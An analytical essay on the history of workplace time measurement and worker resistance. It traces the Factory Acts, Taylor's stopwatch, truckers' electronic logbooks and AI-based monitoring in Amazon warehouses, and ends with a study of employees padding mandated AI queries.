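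The campaigners had failed to win a limit on adult hours, but they had gained inspectors. Under the *Factories Act 1833*, an inspector could enter a working mill at any time of day or night, question anyone there under oath, and make rules that owners had to follow. He could also order owners to register the children's hours, and copy the books. Mills had long kept records of their workers' time, and the state could now demand such records as evidence against the mill.

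Proving a child's age was harder, since the state did not register births in England until 1837. A surgeon had to certify that the child had "the ordinary Strength and Appearance" of a child of nine. Parents who needed the wages and owners who needed the children both had a reason to lie.

Local magistrates were another obstacle. According to *Factory Act Legislation*, an older history, one mill owner in eleven was convicted in 1835, and more would have been if fewer magistrates had had ties to the trade. Leonard Horner inspected factories, mostly in Lancashire, for twenty-six years. Bernice Martin's *Leonard Horner* credits him and his colleagues with making the experiment work, so that Parliament later extended it to other industries.

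The Act's effect on child labour is less clear. William Cooke Taylor, a critic of the Act, counted 21,977 factory workers aged nine to thirteen in Manchester in May 1835 and 10,627 in February 1839. Some of the missing children may have obtained certificates falsely stating that they were thirteen. The economic historian Clark Nardinelli thought that rising incomes and new machinery were already reducing child labour and that the law sped this up. The fall in the share of young workers in Stockport before 1835 supports his view.

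### Did the big mills want the law?

The economist Howard Marvel argued in *Factory Regulation* (1977) that large steam-powered mills supported the 1833 Act because it would hurt their smaller rivals. Jane Takes On History's *Bootleggers, Baptists, and Child Labor* (2020) explains the reasoning. Water-powered mills stopped in droughts and floods, and their owners wanted children to work long hours afterwards to catch up. They also employed more children. A limit on children's hours would therefore cut the output of water mills, raise the price of yarn and leave the steam mills better off. Marvel found that once the Act was in force, the courts penalised small mills disproportionately.

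The premise about children looks sound. *Child Labor and the Factory Acts* (Nardinelli, 1980) reports from inspectors' returns that the proportion of children was 50 to 200 per cent higher in water mills than in steam mills. The prosecutions are weaker evidence because small mills may have broken the law more often. Marvel was also not certain which explanation was right.

The Act also fits his theory badly. Parliament let water mills make up lost time at three hours a week for up to six months, so an owner who lost a full 69-hour week to drought could recover it in twenty-three weeks. A longer stoppage would still have reduced his output, but a Parliament that wanted to cripple water mills would probably not have made this concession. It also exempted silk mills from the minimum age of nine and let children under thirteen work ten hours a day in them, although silk relied on children more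 than any other textile trade.

Mill owners did not divide neatly by power source either. Toms and Shepherd note that Holland Hoole, who ran a steam mill in Manchester, argued against shorter hours alongside Robert Hyde Greg, whose mill at Quarry Bank ran on water. Greg's figures shaped the Commission's report more than anyone else's, which makes it less likely that the resulting law was designed to harm mills like his.

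The economic historian Karl Polanyi thought that landowners were behind the factory laws. Mill owners wanted cheap food, which threatened rents, and landowners retaliated by taking up the mill workers' cause. This helps explain why so many of the movement's leaders in Parliament were Tories. But Polanyi also claimed that working people had hardly any part in the movement, overlooking the committees that kept pressing the demand for years after Parliament had refused it. Marvel is more persuasive on the general point that some employers will support regulation when it costs their competitors more.

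### The last hour of the day

The owners' main argument against a ten-hour day was that it would ruin them. Senior claimed in 1837 that a mill earned its whole profit in the last hour of the day. This could be true only if almost all of a mill's costs were fixed, but a mill that closed earlier spun less yarn, so it also bought less cotton and paid less in piece rates.

Toms and Shepherd compared what mill owners told Parliament with their surviving ledgers. Greg gave the Commission figures implying that about 71 per cent of his costs, excluding raw cotton, were fixed, but he included depreciation that does not appear in his own accounts. One of the commissioners, Edward Tufnell, then published the accounts of an unnamed mill to show how low profits were. The figures for 1829 to 1831 exactly match Greg's private ledger for Quarry Bank. Tufnell's report left out the Greg family's mill at Bury,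 which made far more money.

Some mill owners supported the ten-hour day in the 1840s, including John Fielden of Todmorden and William Kenworthy of Blackburn. Both worked in weaving districts with many unemployed handloom weavers, where riots were a real danger. They thought shorter hours would spread the work, and they wanted a law so that competitors would have to follow. Their side put fixed costs at about 0.3 old pence per pound of yarn, while Henry and Edmund Ashworth, who opposed them, calculated 3.9 pence. Horner's figures for two mills averaged about one penny. Toms and Shepherd later classified the costs in the Ashworths' ledger and calculated 1.9 pence.

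In that ledger, the Ashworths' mill had fixed costs of £2,502 and a profit of £2,712, so it took in £5,214 a year above the costs that varied with output. If hours fell from 69 to 60 a week and output fell in proportion, that sum would drop to £4,534 and profit to £2,032. Senior was wrong, since the mill would have kept three-quarters of its profit. But an owner who expected to lose the other quarter had good reason to fight shorter hours, and even better reason not to shorten his own while other mills ran on.

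Output need not fall in proportion to hours, however. Trials in Preston, where mills cut their hours without losing output, impressed Horner. Toms and Shepherd found that the average return on capital in their samples of cotton firms rose from 6.6 per cent in 1836–47 to 11.8 per cent in 1849–60. The earlier period included a severe depression, so we can't credit the shorter day with the increase, but the ruin owners had predicted did not happen.

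### Ten hours won and partly lost

Ashley tried to add a ten-hour limit to the 1844 factory bill. The Commons voted for it in March, then reversed the vote in May after Robert Peel's government threatened to resign. The Act that passed required owners to time the protected workers by a public clock, or another clock in open view that the inspector approved, so managers could no longer add ten minutes by moving the hands, as they could in the 1820s.

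Fielden finally got the Ten Hours Act through Parliament in 1847. Toms and Shepherd think the campaigners' accounts sped up the victory, which is plausible, but other things had changed too. Trade was so bad that many mills were already working short hours, and many Tory landowners were still angry with the manufacturers over the 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, which had protected British grain prices.

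Employers soon found a way round the Act. Women and young people could legally work at any time between 5.30 in the morning and 8.30 at night, up to the permitted number of hours each. Some owners employed them in relays, sending them away and calling them back through the day, so that men could keep the machines running for up to fifteen hours. An inspector could see whether a mill was running but could not follow each worker in and out. The encyclopaedia entry *Factory Acts* quotes one who complained that "the lights in the window will discover the one but not the other". Magistrates often acquitted the owners, and in February 1850 the Court of Exchequer ruled that the Act of 1844 did not forbid relays.

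Ashley then accepted a compromise, which many northern campaigners called a betrayal. Women and young people would work ten and a half hours on weekdays instead of ten, but they all had to work within the same twelve-hour period. An inspector could now prove a violation by finding one woman at her loom after six. The new rule did not cover children, so some owners used them to assist the men in the evening until Parliament closed this gap in 1853. Men's hours still had no legal limit, but few mills could run without women and young people, so most men went home at six too.

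### The right to strike and the right to leave

Workers relied on Parliament partly because the Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 let magistrates jail them for up to three months, without a jury, for joining together to raise wages or shorten hours. Workers went on strike anyway, including the Manchester spinners in 1818. Francis Place, a retired London tailor, and the radical politician Joseph Hume persuaded Parliament to repeal the Acts in 1824. A wave of strikes followed, and employers demanded that Parliament restore the Acts.

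In 1825 Parliament narrowed what unions could do, though it did not restore the Combination Acts. Workers could meet and agree on wages and hours, but they could not "molest" or "obstruct" anyone, and judges interpreted those words broadly. Workers who combined over anything else, such as whom the employer hired or how he ran the machines, could still be prosecuted for conspiracy. It was therefore much safer for a union to demand a ten-hour day than the removal of an overlooker.

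Quitting was risky as well. Under the Master and Servant Act of 1823, workers who left before the end of a contract, including strikers who walked out without notice, could get three months' hard labour, while an employer who broke the same contract could only be sued for money. Thompson cites many cases from a Staffordshire newspaper of 1853–54 in which pottery owners had workers fined or imprisoned for neglecting work, often on Mondays and Tuesdays, which the owners treated as a breach of the annual hiring agreement.

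These laws changed after 1867, when many working men in the towns gained the vote. The Trade Union Act of 1871 gave unions legal status and protected their funds. In 1875 Parliament legalised peaceful picketing and ended conspiracy prosecutions for strike action that would be lawful if one person did it. It also made breach of an employment contract a civil matter, with a few exceptions such as gas and water workers. By then unions could also win shorter hours for men. Engineers in Newcastle struck for about five months in 1871 and won a nine-hour day without any new law.

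### Saturday for Monday

Other workers gave up Saint Monday, the custom of taking Monday off, and gained a Saturday half-holiday. The historian Douglas Reid argued that Saint Monday stayed common until the middle of the nineteenth century, when the half-holiday gradually replaced it. *The Working Week in the Long Nineteenth Century* (Tiratelli, 2022) summarises Reid's explanation that employers supported a free Saturday afternoon because they wanted workers to turn up on Monday, and moral reformers supported it because they wanted workers sober. Trade unions also backed it, according to The Independent, because they hoped it would make working people more respectable. Thomas Wright reported in 1867, in *Working Men's Saturdays*, that men who had the half-holiday no longer thought of Sunday as the only day worth loving.

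Hans-Joachim Voth disagreed about the dates, concluding that Saint Monday had largely gone from London by 1800 and finding little sign of it in the North. Tiratelli tested this with the dates of political meetings and riots, reasoning that a crowd can gather only when people are free. In Manchester and Blackburn, 55 per cent of political meetings in the first two decades of the nineteenth century took place on a Monday, but only 18 per cent did twenty years later. Monday remained the most popular day for riots in Manchester, Liverpool and Glasgow until the 1860s. Meetings and riots are an indirect measure, and nobody knows how many of the people there had skipped work. Still, these figures are hard to reconcile with Voth's view that northerners never kept the custom.

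The dates also suggest that Reid's exchange did not happen everywhere. Mill workers in Manchester had mostly lost their Mondays off before the law gave them Saturday afternoons in 1850. Reid's account is more convincing for workshops and mines, where workers still had time off on Mondays to give up. At Wylam Colliery in Northumberland, men often worked short Mondays until the 1850s, when they exchanged this optional break for a regular half-day on Saturdays.

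### What employers kept

The table shows when the main limits on employers began to work, counting from Arkwright's mill at Cromford in 1771.

| Limit on employers | Date | Years after Cromford |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors to enforce children's hours | 1833 | 62 |
| Guards on dangerous machinery | 1844 | 73 |
| A fixed working day for women and young people in textiles | 1850 | 79 |
| No prison for most workers who quit | 1875 | 104 |
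| Strikes no longer a criminal conspiracy | 1875 | 104 |
| Written notice of fines | 1896 | 125 |

Progress was not steady. Employers campaigned against the rules on guarding machinery, and Parliament weakened them in 1856.

After the working day was shortened, mill owners still set the speed of the machines, chose the overlookers and dismissed whom they liked. If the Preston mills produced as much in fewer hours, their workers must have produced more per hour. The Truck Act of 1896 limited fines, mainly by requiring employers to state them in advance and keep them reasonable, but employers could still write the rules.

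Workers gained some control over how employers measured their work. From 1860 coal miners could appoint and pay a checkweighman to watch the weighing of the coal that determined their wages. From 1891 textile mills had to give weavers and some other piece workers written details of the work and the rate, so they could calculate their own pay. These rights are the closest nineteenth-century equivalent to letting workers see and challenge the data behind an AI score. Miners and weavers won them long after they had stopped fighting over whether to work by the clock.

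## Did the pattern return with the stopwatch and the electronic logbook?

Two later attempts to measure working time have lasted long enough to show whether the pattern returned. In the 1880s the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor began timing factory jobs with a stopwatch. Since December 2017 the US government has required most long-haul trucks to carry an electronic logbook that records when the driver is working. The moulders who objected to the stopwatch in 1911 and the truckers who objected to the logbook in 2017 were already used to working by the clock, so unfamiliarity cannot explain their objections.

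### How Taylor timed a job

Taylor wanted to end "soldiering", his word for workers' deliberate limits on output. As *Taylor and "Scientific Management"* explains, workers held back because they believed some of them would lose their jobs if they produced more, whereas Taylor told Congress in 1912 that higher output would create jobs. The London hatters had deliberately limited their output long before Taylor, stopping at eight hats a day.

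His remedy was to find out how long each job should take. In *Principles of Scientific Management*, Taylor (1911) tells the investigator to pick ten or fifteen workers who are especially good at a job, divide it into its smallest movements and time each one. The investigator drops the useless movements and combines the quickest version of the others into a standard method. He then adds an allowance for rest and unavoidable delays to get a standard time. This gave managers knowledge that workmen had previously passed on by word of mouth.

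The employer then set a rate to make people meet the standard. At the Midvale steelworks in Philadelphia, men had turned four or five forgings a day at 50 cents each. Taylor timed the job and decided that a good man could turn ten. A man now got 35 cents a forging if he finished ten sound ones in a day, and 25 cents if he finished fewer. Five forgings had earned him $2.50, and ten now earned him $3.50, but nine earned only $2.25. A man who doubled his output from five to ten got 40 per cent more pay, and the labour cost of each forging fell by 30 per cent. This is what Taylor meant in *Shop Management* by combining high wages with low labour cost.

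Midvale's machinists had already fought Taylor over output. He told Congress that they broke parts of their machines on purpose to show that their foreman was driving them too hard. Taylor fined them for every breakage, whatever the cause, until the breakages stopped.

### The strike at Watertown

The army was more receptive to Taylor than the navy was. According to *Den första strejken och dess följdverkningar* (2020), a Swedish essay on the strike, officers had tried his methods in several army workshops on their own initiative and met hardly any resistance. General William Crozier, who ran the army's weapons production, then brought the full system to the Watertown Arsenal in Massachusetts.

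On 10 August 1911 a time-study man used a stopwatch to time one of the arsenal's moulders, who made the sand moulds for metal castings. The moulders met that evening and wrote to the commanding officer. They called the stopwatch "the limit of our endurance" and "un-American in principle", and asked him to stop using it. The next day a moulder named Joseph Cooney refused to be timed. The arsenal dismissed him, and the other moulders walked out. They returned after a week, with a promise of an investigation.

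Pay was not the immediate grievance, because the arsenal guaranteed each man's day wage and added a premium if he beat the standard time. But the moulders could expect the standard to tighten later, and the petition shows that they also felt insulted.

The House of Representatives appointed a committee of three, chaired by William B. Wilson, a former official of the miners' union. Taylor testified for four days in January 1912, and the ordeal left him bitter and angry, according to *Stopwatch*, Kikim Media's documentary about him. The committee recommended no law because it thought these systems were too new for anyone to judge their effects on health and pay.

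The unions kept lobbying, and in March 1915 Congress barred the army and navy from using their budgets to pay the salary of any manager who timed an employee's work with a stopwatch or similar device. The budgets also could not fund bonuses, except as rewards for suggestions. Congress renewed these limits until 1949. They applied only to government work, and Watertown kept other parts of Taylor's system, such as central planning.

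### Hoxie's investigation and what followed

The federal Commission on Industrial Relations asked Robert Hoxie, a labour economist, to examine how time study worked in practice. He visited about thirty-five workplaces in 1915 with two assistants, one representing management and the other the unions. He found that standards set with a stopwatch depended on the investigator's decisions about whom to time, which readings to discard and how much to allow for rest, so two investigators could set very different standards for the same job. Few employers followed Taylor's whole procedure, and some used the stopwatch mainly to speed people up.

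Hirose, a Japanese management scholar, shows that the Commission never adopted Hoxie's book, which is sometimes mistaken for its official verdict. Hirose also notes that critics doubted whether management's representative was qualified. The unions' representative, John Frey, edited the moulders' journal, so he was hardly neutral about stopwatches. But *A Mental Revolution*, a collection of essays on Taylor's legacy, supports Hoxie's point about partial adoption. It blames much of the unions' hostility on employers who adopted the time studies and ignored the rest of Taylor's system.

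Congress did not pay managers in private industry, so workers there lacked that source of leverage. The Daily Mining Gazette's *Scientific management affected work in the copper mines* (2024) reports one miner's evidence. Patrick Dunnigan told a federal inquiry in 1914 that 14 or 15 cars of ore a shift had been acceptable at a Michigan mine in 1911, until the quota rose to 20. He had joined the copper strike of July 1913, which the union lost. The strike was also about hours, new drills and union recognition.

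Even without strikes, some firms around Philadelphia had so many problems installing the system that they gave it up, according to the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Scientific Management*, but consultants spread versions of it widely. Knowt's *Whose Standards?*, a set of study notes on American workshops between 1900 and 1920, describes strikes over time clocks and work tickets, but less resistance in non-union shops, where some workers welcomed the premiums. Where managers timed jobs, workers who had limited output openly began to do so in secret.

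Some unions bargained over the standards instead of trying to abolish them. Around 1920 the Amalgamated Clothing Workers accepted production standards in Chicago, on condition that the union shared in setting them. The ladies' garment workers' union made a similar agreement in Cleveland, and in 1941 it set up its own engineering department, which taught union representatives to do time studies. The car workers' union won the right to strike over production standards during its contract with General Motors. As with the miners' checkweighman, the measuring continued, but workers had someone who could dispute the result.

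### What the logging device records

Truckers have a much longer history of evasion. Federal rules have limited their hours since the 1930s, and Levinson writes in *'Data Driven' Review* that drivers, employers and customers have dodged them for just as long when money was at stake. A driver may now drive for up to eleven hours within fourteen hours of starting work, and must then take ten hours off. Most long-haul drivers are paid by the mile, so waiting at a warehouse often earns them little or nothing while using up the fourteen hours. A driver with a paper log could record the wait as rest.

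The electronic device connects to the engine and records the time, location, miles, engine hours and driver's identity. It switches the log to "driving" when the truck starts moving. It isn't required to record speed or braking. Land Line, the magazine of the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, points out that paper logs worked in blocks of fifteen minutes, while the device counts to the second. A driver who can't find a parking space now has to worry about running out of time.

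The sociologist Karen Levy began studying truckers in 2011, when she heard on the radio that the government planned to monitor them and went to a truck stop that afternoon, as she told New America's *In it for the Long Haul*. The drivers she met felt that the electronic logbook implied they were liars. In Truckers News' *New book considers the impact of electronic logging devices on drivers*, she says many of them thought the real problems were low pay and long waits at warehouses, which the logbook did not fix.

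They also had reason to worry about their employers. Levy, in *Labor Under Many Eyes*, compares the mandate to a law that makes everyone buy a phone for calls when the only phones on sale also track location and take photos. Companies that had to buy a logging device often bought a fleet-management system with it, which could show how fast a driver went, how much fuel he used and, with AI cameras, whether his eyelids were drooping.

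The owner-operators' association fought the devices in court. A federal court struck down an earlier rule in 2011 because regulators had not dealt with the danger that employers would use the devices to harass drivers. Congress ordered a new rule the next year. FMCSA's *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents* (2015), the final rule from the agency that regulates trucking, includes replies to objections about harassment, unreasonable searches and self-incrimination. The association sued again and lost in 2016.

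In an early poll by Overdrive, a magazine for owner-operators, as many as 71 per cent of independent drivers said they would leave the industry. By June 2017, 26 per cent of owner-operators said so, or 37 per cent including those who would stay only if they found a truck with an engine from before 2000, which the rule exempts. But Dills (2018), in *New bill would require study of driver loss*, reported more one-truck firms in business in the first quarter of 2018 than a year earlier. That count doesn't rule out Levy's claim that experienced drivers left and newcomers replaced them, but it shows that a poll is a poor guide to how many people will quit.

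### Did the devices make trucking safer?

Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller studied four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to September 2018. The University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices* describes their method. Eight large carriers had installed electronic logbooks years before they had to, so the mandate changed little for them. The researchers compared them with smaller carriers, which mostly waited until the law forced them. More dangerous weather or traffic should affect both groups, so any remaining difference between them could be the effect of the mandate.

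One-truck carriers had 43 per cent fewer violations of the hours rules after the mandate and 26 per cent more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely. The University of Arkansas' *Trucking Accidents Up After Electronic Logging Device Mandate, Study Finds* (2021) reports that crashes rose by 11.6 per cent among owner-operators and 9 per cent among carriers with two to twenty trucks. Balthrop thinks drivers were trying to fit the same trips into strictly counted hours. The device made it harder to falsify hours but did not have to record speed, so some drivers broke the speed limit instead.

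The evidence for worse driving is stronger than the evidence for more crashes. Small carriers differ from eight very large ones in many ways, and the data end five months after strict enforcement began on 1 April 2018. Freight prices were also unusually high that year. The University of Arkansas' *Has the ELD Mandate Affected Trucking Prices* notes that carriers used to drive more when prices rose. The mandate limited this, but extra miles could still account for some of the extra crashes. The researchers concluded only that small carriers' crashes did not fall and may have risen.

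An analyst quoted in CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate* found that speeding violations fell sharply across the industry between the eight months before April 2018 and the eight months after. Electronic logbooks were already compulsory for more than three months of his "before" period, so it is a poor baseline for the mandate. He also credits fleet systems that let managers see a truck's speed. If he is right, drivers slowed down where someone was measuring their speed, which is compatible with unmonitored small operators speeding up.

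Later figures confirm that compliance improved, but not that safety did. According to FMCSA's *Electronic Logging Devices* (2023), 1.19 per cent of driver inspections cited an hours violation in December 2017, compared with 0.68 per cent since April 2018. Five years after strict enforcement began, the government could not say whether the mandate had improved safety, according to FreightWaves' *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues*. Overdrive's *New truck crash stats show safety improved* reports that deaths in crashes involving large trucks fell from 5,959 in 2022 to 5,340 in 2024, but the rule was in force throughout, so the fall is little evidence of its effect.

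The mandate was still in force in late 2026. FMCSA's *Secretary Duffy Celebrates One Year of Delivering for American Truckers* (2026) confirms the exemption for older trucks. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Hours of Service Pilot Programs* (2026) reports that the agency plans trials in 2027 that would let some drivers pause the fourteen-hour clock or split their rest differently.

Evasion has continued too. On 12 November 2026 the agency took 133 devices off its approved list, the most it had ever removed at once. *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List* (Lockridge, 2026) describes the agency's allegation that some providers ran a support line carriers could call to erase driving time while the truck was on the road. The agency also alleged that others produced logs in which trucks travelled at up to 130 miles an hour, which made the driving time look shorter. Manufacturers certify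 their own devices, and the American Trucking Associations, which represents large carriers, wants independent testers to do it instead.

### Where these cases depart from the mills

| Resistance | Stopwatch | Logging device |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Before the stopwatch and after it | Before the device and after it |
| Machine-breaking | Midvale, in Taylor's early years there | No campaign of any size |
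| Collective bargaining | Strike in 1911, agreed standards from about 1920 | Very little |
| Legislation and lawsuits | Ban in government shops, 1915–49 | Earlier rule struck down in 2011, later lawsuit failed |
| Exit | Little sign at Watertown | Many threats before 2017, fewer departures |
| **Did the monitoring survive?** | Yes, with a union say in some industries | Yes, with exemptions |

Evasion came first and lasted longest in both cases, as it had in the mills. Legal limits came much faster at Watertown, where Congress restricted the stopwatch within four years of the strike, than in the cotton mills, where workers waited more than sixty years for effective inspectors. The moulders had an advantage that the copper miners lacked, because Congress paid the moulders' managers and could refuse to fund the timing.

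The Watertown strike also counts against the idea that people will accept discipline if it pays. The moulders walked out although the arsenal offered a premium and guaranteed their wages, whereas clothing workers later accepted standards that their union had helped to set. This looks more like the case of the Manchester spinners, who worked harder once they trusted the piece rate, than like Clark's account, in which workers hire a boss to push them.

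Trucking differs more from the mills. Mill hands campaigned for a legal limit on hours, while truckers, who were paid by the mile and lost money under such a limit, resisted a device that enforced one. The state ordered the monitoring, and private employers added to it. Levy says large carriers supported the mandate partly because it hurt smaller rivals, and Marvel suspected the owners of steam mills of the same motive. The carriers that phoned a support line to erase driving time are more like the mill owners who hid long hours from the inspectors than the workers who dodged the overlooker.

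Union membership among long-haul drivers is also low, and a driver alone in a cab has no coworkers around him to walk out with. The owner-operators' association could sue and lobby, but it never had the moulders' power to stop the work. *ATA, OOIDA back FMCSA ELD removals* (Guthrie, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the association supported the removal of the 133 devices, citing compliance and highway safety. Its members probably also had a commercial reason, since an owner-operator who keeps an honest log loses loads to one who can have his driving time erased.

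## What do AI monitoring systems measure?

The electronic logbook in a truck enforces one limit, the legal maximum for driving hours. In warehouses and offices, employers choose both what to measure and where to set the limit. Software records workers' actions, such as scans, keystrokes and phone calls, turns the records into a score or a flag, and compares the result with a target. The consequences range from a prompt on a screen to dismissal.

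### From a scan to a written warning

Amazon's warehouses are the best-documented example, because officials in the United States and France obtained some of the company's records. The American evidence is in the Senate HELP Committee's *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report by the majority staff under Bernie Sanders, then the committee's chair. Many warehouse workers scan each item they handle, and Amazon uses the scans and workstation logins to calculate four measures.

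| Measure | What it counts | Level that workers or Amazon reported |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | Tasks per hour | Up to 350 for stowing items, 450 for picking them, 600 for sealing small packages |
| Takt time | Average seconds between scans | 7 to 13 seconds |
| Unknown idle time | Time logged off or inactive without a valid reason | Logged-off time counts once it totals 30 minutes |
| Time off task | Unknown idle time, for workers with a lot of it | Applies above one hour in a shift |

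A rate of 600 packages an hour means sealing one every six seconds, or 5,400 in a ten-hour shift with an hour's break. Another worker had to average no more than 13 seconds between scans, including any time he spent stretching, going to the toilet or dealing with a broken machine. That comes to about 2,490 scans over nine working hours. After ten minutes away, he could still meet the target by scanning every 12.8 seconds for the rest of the shift, so a short break has little effect on his average. The greater risk is that the break adds to his idle time.

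On 22 December 2023, software at Amazon's warehouse in DuPont, Washington, recorded 48 minutes of unknown idle time for a worker between 7.30 and 12.10. The worker told his manager that he had needed the toilet several times. The manager, who decided how much of the time to excuse, exempted 14 minutes for walking there and back, noted that the toilet had been open, and gave him a first written warning for the other 34. If the manager had exempted five more minutes, the total would have dropped below the 30 minutes at which Amazon starts counting logged-off time.

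The penalties escalate from a written warning to a final warning to dismissal. In two cases in Amazon's records, more than ten days passed before a manager told the worker about the consequences. After that long, few people could account for a particular half-hour.

Amazon treats slow work differently, comparing people who do the same job in the same building each week. The slowest 5 per cent may face discipline, but only if they are entry-level workers with at least 160 hours at the company and at least five hours on that job during the week. In 2020 they also had to be working at half the expected rate or less, which for a stower expected to handle 250 items an hour meant 125 or fewer. The Committee could not establish whether Amazon still applies this condition. Without it, ten people in a group of 200 would be at risk every week, however fast the group worked.

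Amazon says that it has no "fixed quotas" and rarely dismisses people for being slow. The first statement may be literally true, since the expected rate varies with the building, the season and the number of packages, but a worker in the bottom 5 per cent still has to exceed a certain speed.

Managers are under pressure too. In several warehouses, a program called Apollo lists the slow workers that a junior manager has to check each day. On one checklist, the manager records whether the worker takes less than a second to read the screen. A manager who skipped these checks had to explain herself to her boss.

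Workers told the Committee that working faster earned them no bonus. Many workstations run games in which a player advances by working faster, and some warehouses have given out small prizes such as vending-machine coins. Managers read in Amazon's audit software that workers who played were 20 per cent more productive over time than those who didn't, although fast workers may be more willing to play.

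Early in the pandemic, Amazon stopped disciplining people for speed and errors. Its analysts noticed that managers then issued more warnings for behaviour, attendance and safety. Managers may have been replacing one reason for discipline with another, but pandemic absences and new safety rules could also explain some of the increase.

Amazon accused the Committee of collecting information to "twist it to support a false narrative". The nearly 500 workers who contributed had volunteered their stories, so the rates in the table applied to some workers but may not be typical. The definitions and the toilet warning are better evidence because Amazon supplied them.

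### What a silent scanner means

France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, inspected two Amazon warehouses in 2019. CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) describes three of the signals that Amazon took from workers' scanners, which flagged work that was too fast as well as too slow. One flagged a scanner inactive for ten minutes or more, and another flagged gaps of one to ten minutes. The third, which Amazon called the "Stow Machine Gun", flagged a worker who scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one, because people who rush tend to put things in the wrong place.

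According to Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*, a legal analysis of the case, Amazon told the regulator that a long gap in a worker's recorded activity usually has one of three causes: the equipment has failed, the worker needs help with the task, or the worker has taken an unauthorised break. All three look the same in the data and appear as a blue bar on the supervisor's dashboard, so someone has to ask the worker which it was.

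Amazon also compared workers with their own past performance. If someone's performance fell by more than 10 per cent from one week to the next, Amazon sent a letter to discuss retraining. An unusually good week therefore raised the standard for the next one. A person who stowed 300 items an hour one week would get a letter for falling below 270 the next, even if they were still faster than everyone else.

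Amazon said it needed the data to catch mistakes quickly, keep the warehouse safe, move people to where the work was, plan teams and decide who needed training. The CNIL accepted that Amazon's business could justify the scanners, but objected to how detailed the data was and fined the company €32 million in December 2023. Two years later France's highest administrative court cut the fine to €15 million. PPC Land reports that the court accepted all three signals but objected to Amazon keeping the data for 31 days.

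### What AI adds to counting

Most of this needs no AI, since an ordinary database can count scans and rank people by speed. AI makes more difference where work is hard to count, because a model can process speech, text and video.

Timing a task can miss the reasons it takes long. The pharmacist Lannie Duong saw patients with chronic illnesses at a clinic, often through an interpreter. Her employer timed her calls and appointments and asked in performance reviews why she took so long, according to ABC News' *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (2026), an Associated Press report. The length of an appointment does not show that an interpreter had to repeat every sentence. Software that transcribed her calls could detect the interpreter and allow for the extra time, but it could also mark her on tone, wording or how closely she followed a script.

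*When 'Bossware' Manages Workers* (Tung, Sonn and colleagues, 2025) lists the powers that monitoring software, which critics call "bossware", adds to those an employer already has. The software can flag infractions that a human manager would probably have missed, and it can add up minor ones until they justify discipline. It can also continuously track voice, facial expression, body movements and heart rate. The report was written for the National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for workers, and it describes what the software makes possible without measuring how often employers use it in these ways.

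Checking every call also produces more mistakes than checking a few. Suppose that one call in 200 really breaks a rule, and that the software catches every such call but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the good ones. In 1,000 calls it would flag the 5 bad ones and about 10 good ones, so two-thirds of its flags would be wrong even though it judged 99 per cent of the calls correctly. A worker who takes 50 calls a day would get about ten false flags a month. A supervisor with the same error rate who listened to five of that worker's calls a month would wrongly fault one about every twenty months. If a person listens to each flagged call, the software still saves a lot of listening, but if the flags go straight into a score, the false ones count against the worker.

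Inferences about emotion are harder for workers to check than measurements of time. A packer can check a figure for idle time against her own watch, and some Amazon workers keep their own records for this purpose, but someone with a low score for warmth has nothing comparable to check it against. Emotion-recognition software typically compares a voice or face with examples that people have labelled "angry" or "calm" and picks the closest label. It can therefore learn how others would describe an expression, which isn't necessarily what the person felt.

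*Are You Sure You're Not Being Surveilled At Work?* (Lansing, 2026) describes a report on workplace monitoring in California, published in October 2026 by the Berkeley Labor Center and a coalition of labour and research groups. Workers in health care, warehousing, software, cleaning and hotels described systems that collected fingerprints, facial features, eye movements or voice characteristics, and some of the systems kept collecting data outside working hours. The director of one group in the coalition said that the secret tracking of emotions was among the most frightening things they had learned.

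The report relies on the experience of 25 workers, which is enough to show that these practices occur in many kinds of work but not how many workers they affect. Lansing also points to racial bias in facial recognition, which would make errors more common for some workers than for others. By the time the report appeared, California had banned employers from using AI surveillance to track or predict workers' emotions. The ban is in one of four new laws that the coalition considers insufficient.

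### How many workers does this affect?

The term "electronic monitoring" covers both door badges and software that scores speech, so broad claims about it provide little information about AI. The Associated Press refers to thousands of employers using tools that spread during the pandemic. The California Labor Lab, a research centre at the University of California, San Francisco, calls electronic monitoring widespread.

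Amazon's size helps show how many people work under the kind of system described above. In 2023 the company ran 168 of the 255 American warehouses with more than 1,000 employees, and employed nearly 80 per cent of the workers in warehouses of that size. Its French warehouses had 6,200 permanent and 21,000 temporary workers in 2019, and the CNIL found that each warehouse employee got a scanner. These figures cover only one company, though, and Amazon says its speed-related discipline covers only a minority of its fulfilment-centre workers. UC Riverside's *Protecting Workers in the Age of AI* reports that other large logistics employers in southern California are also increasingly using automated monitoring and productivity tracking.

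Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Yale, told Reuters that logging keystrokes exposes office workers to a degree of real-time surveillance that only delivery drivers and gig workers had previously experienced (*Meta to capture employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data*, 2026).

### Counting how much people use AI

Some employers now measure whether their staff use AI. In November 2026 the Washington Post reported that some workplaces require employees to use a set number of tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models read and write, or to spend a certain amount of time on AI platforms (quoted in Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?*, 2026). Employers want staff to get past the effort of learning a new tool, but employees can easily inflate a count of tokens or queries.

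In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied a large medical-device company that told about 5,000 employees to send its AI assistant at least 200 queries a month. Many more people tried the assistant, but their monthly totals clustered at the required 200, and 31 per cent of the queries were repeats or had nothing to do with work.

The company then halved the target to 100. Branches made the change at different times, so Gong and colleagues could compare those that had switched with those that had not. The lower target cut the number of queries by 30 per cent, and repeated or off-task queries made up about 90 per cent of the drop. The number of useful queries hardly changed, and sales staff sold 7 per cent more a month. The comparison is reliable only if the branches that switched early would otherwise have done about as well as the rest, but it is good evidence that most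 of the extra queries under the higher target were padding.

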